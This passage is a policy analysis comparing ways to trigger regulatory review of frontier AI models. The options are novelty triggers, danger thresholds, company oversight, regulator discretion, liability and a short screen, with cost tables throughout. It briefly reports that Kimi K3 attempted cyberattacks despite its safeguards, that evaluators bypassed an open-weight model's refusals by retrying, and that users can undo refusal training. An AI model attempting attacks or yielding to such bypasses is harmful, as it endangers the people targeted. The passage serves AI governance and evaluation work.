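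Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulation on average, well behind the most capable American models, which averaged 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so with an average of 20 flaws. The simulated network also had no active defenders. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the simulation, so a trigger based on new capabilities would have led to a review of Mythos but not of Kimi K3.

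Weak safeguards are a greater problem when a developer publishes a model's weights. According to UK AISI, the developer can never again monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When one open-weight model refused some test tasks, evaluators got past the refusals just by trying again.

A follower can also offer existing capabilities at a new, lower price. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek's model, even though that model did nothing unprecedented.

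Moonshot has adopted its own novelty rule. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule would still let Moonshot publish weights that match what a closed competitor already offers. The company also removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which should reduce the danger whether or not the model's capabilities are unprecedented.

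Drafters can deal with most later models that match an earlier model's capabilities by comparing safeguards too, as the European code's similarity tests already do. If a reviewer had approved a closed model because its developer monitored every user, an equally capable open-weight model would then not count as familiar.

Reviewing the first model can also help defenders prepare for later models with similar capabilities. If a 20-business-day review began the day a closed model came out, and an open-weight model caught up 93 days later, defenders would have about nine weeks to act on the findings.

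### Four alternatives

#### Danger thresholds alone

A danger threshold works better than a novelty trigger for models that match an earlier model's abilities. If the threshold were completing the 32-step attack, both Mythos and Kimi K3 would face review, regardless of which came first. It also wouldn't trigger review for harmless new abilities. But it covers only listed harms, so Alder 3 would not face review unless the list included unattended laboratories.

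Regular updates to the list would help. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address, and keep the definition current. CAISI could then add a hazard soon after somebody recognised it, but the list would still omit hazards nobody had recognised. The thresholds that companies set for themselves have the same limitation.

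#### Oversight of companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their illustrative law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in one process can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

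Under company-wide oversight, regulators need not decide whether an update creates a new model. They can also examine risks that no single model presents. Suppose Alder has a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot. Each might pass its own review, but together they could be dangerous. The oversight would also cover stolen research secrets, sabotage by employees and the quiet removal of internal safety checks.

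Under the proposal, novelty could still lead to disclosure, and regulators could then decide whether to investigate further. Developers might have to report at regular intervals whether they had discovered major new capabilities, and disclose between reports any decision likely to produce a substantial gain.

The approach works least well for small companies and those behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. A company could also split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They think this would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier, and the law already has ways to treat related companies as one.

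A self-regulatory organisation is another form of company oversight, and Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear the industry would control it or its rules would stifle innovation, but Lawfare argues that careful design can limit both risks. Such a body could probably revise a novelty trigger faster than Congress, but developers would have more influence over the revision.

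#### Regulator discretion

Officials who choose cases individually can pass over a model with a new translation skill and investigate a later model that looks ordinary but has poor safeguards. To choose well, they need to know and understand what companies are building. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. This is a reason to doubt officials' case-by-case choices, but it would also make it harder for them to write a good automatic rule.

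Officials also face uneven pressure, because a company will complain immediately about an unnecessary review, while harm from failing to require one may not appear for months. After an accident the pressure may reverse, and officials may start reviewing everything to avoid blame.

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by making review the default and letting officials waive it if they publish a reason. Officials could then write one paragraph to exempt an AI system that translates better than earlier ones. If they waived the review of Alder 3, outsiders could read their reason and challenge it. Lobbyists could obtain waivers much more easily if officials didn't have to publish their reasons.

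#### Liability after harm

Liability leaves the decision to the developer but makes it pay if harm results. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American common law already imposes a duty of reasonable care. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set out that duty more specifically for developers of certain frontier models. The state's attorney general could have sought damages if a breach caused critical harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

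This approach is attractive because nobody has to define novelty. Alder can use everything it knows about its model to decide whether a review is worth buying. But its incentive to buy one is too weak if it could not pay for the harm. Suppose Alder has $2 billion in assets and could cause a $10 billion loss. With the same 1 per cent and 30 per cent figures, review saves Alder an expected 0.01 × 0.3 × $2 billion, or $6 million, and saves society $30 million. If the review costs $10 million, Alder will not buy it, even though it is worth the money to society.

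The gap widens if victims cannot prove what happened. If a claim has only a 50 per cent chance of success, the review is worth $3 million to Alder. Proof would be especially hard if an attacker had modified a downloaded model and run it privately. Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims, but insurers would also have little experience of unprecedented hazards.

Liability works better alongside review than in place of it. A court could treat a developer's refusal to act on a reviewer's warning as evidence of carelessness, which would give reviewers some influence even if they could not block a release.

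| Approach | Alder 3 | A follower with weaker safeguards | A harmless new ability | Weak security at a large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic novelty trigger | Review | No review, unless the rule compares safeguards | Often an unnecessary review | Reviewers may not look |
| Danger threshold | No review if the hazard is not on the list | Review if the hazard is on the list | No review | Reviewers may not look |
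| Company oversight | Scrutiny if Alder is large enough | No scrutiny if the developer is small | Little extra work | Direct scrutiny |
| Regulator discretion | Review if officials notice | Review if officials notice | Officials can skip it | Officials can investigate |
| Liability | Payment after harm | Payment after harm, if victims can trace it | No cost | Payment after harm |

### A short screen before the full review

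A two-stage design is a middle option between reviewing every novel model and reviewing none. Novelty automatically triggers a short screen by outsiders, and a full review follows only if the screen's findings call for it. The European code has a similar process, except that the developer runs the lighter tests itself, and the results can lead to a broader or full assessment.

For Alder 3, a team might spend five working days repeating some of Alder's tests, reading the laboratory logs and interviewing staff. It would order a full review if it found a plausible route to serious harm, safeguards that failed, or unexplained differences from Alder's scores. UK AISI and CAISI have shown that outsiders can learn useful things quickly. They first published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before the planned release of its weights, although they could run only selected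 cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

To compare the designs, suppose a screen costs $1 million and a full review $10 million. The screen flags 80 per cent of hazardous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. The other figures are the same as in the Alder example. The table gives the expected benefit minus the cost for 100 novel models.

| Chance of a hazard in each model | Full review of every model | Screen first |
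|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$970 million | −$176 million |
| 0.1% | −$700 million | +$39 million |
| 1% | +$2.0 billion | +$2.2 billion |
| 2% | +$5.0 billion | +$4.6 billion |

If 1 per cent of novel models are hazardous, about 11 of the 100 models go on to full review after screening. The total cost falls from $1 billion to about $207 million, but the regulator gives up a fifth of the protection. Screening is worth its cost if at least about one novel model in 1,200 is hazardous, compared with one in 300 for full review of every model. People can therefore disagree much more about the danger and still agree on screening. Above about 1.3 per cent, full review of every novel model is better, because the hazards that screening misses cost more than it saves.

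Screening also makes it less work to check developers who trail the frontier. A regulator could screen every open-weight release within a year of the frontier, whether or not its capabilities were new, and focus on its safeguards. This screening should happen before the developer publishes the weights.

The design's main weakness is that a short screen is least reliable for the hazards that make new capabilities worrying. Reviewers can quickly run an established cyber test, but they may have no test for an unfamiliar ability. A screen of five working days would also be too short for them to watch Alder 3 complete a nine-day laboratory run, so they would have to rely on Alder's logs.

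The regulator also has to decide what happens when a screen is inconclusive. If doubt leads to full review, many more harmless models may be reviewed. Suppose the share of harmless models sent to full review rises from 10 per cent to 50 per cent and the screen detects no more hazards. At a 1 per cent chance of a hazard, the net benefit of screening falls to about $1.8 billion, below that of reviewing everything. If doubt leads to release, the developer benefits from the missing evidence, which an automatic trigger was supposed to prevent. One compromise is to require full review after an inconclusive screen only where the possible harm is catastrophic or the developer plans to publish the weights.
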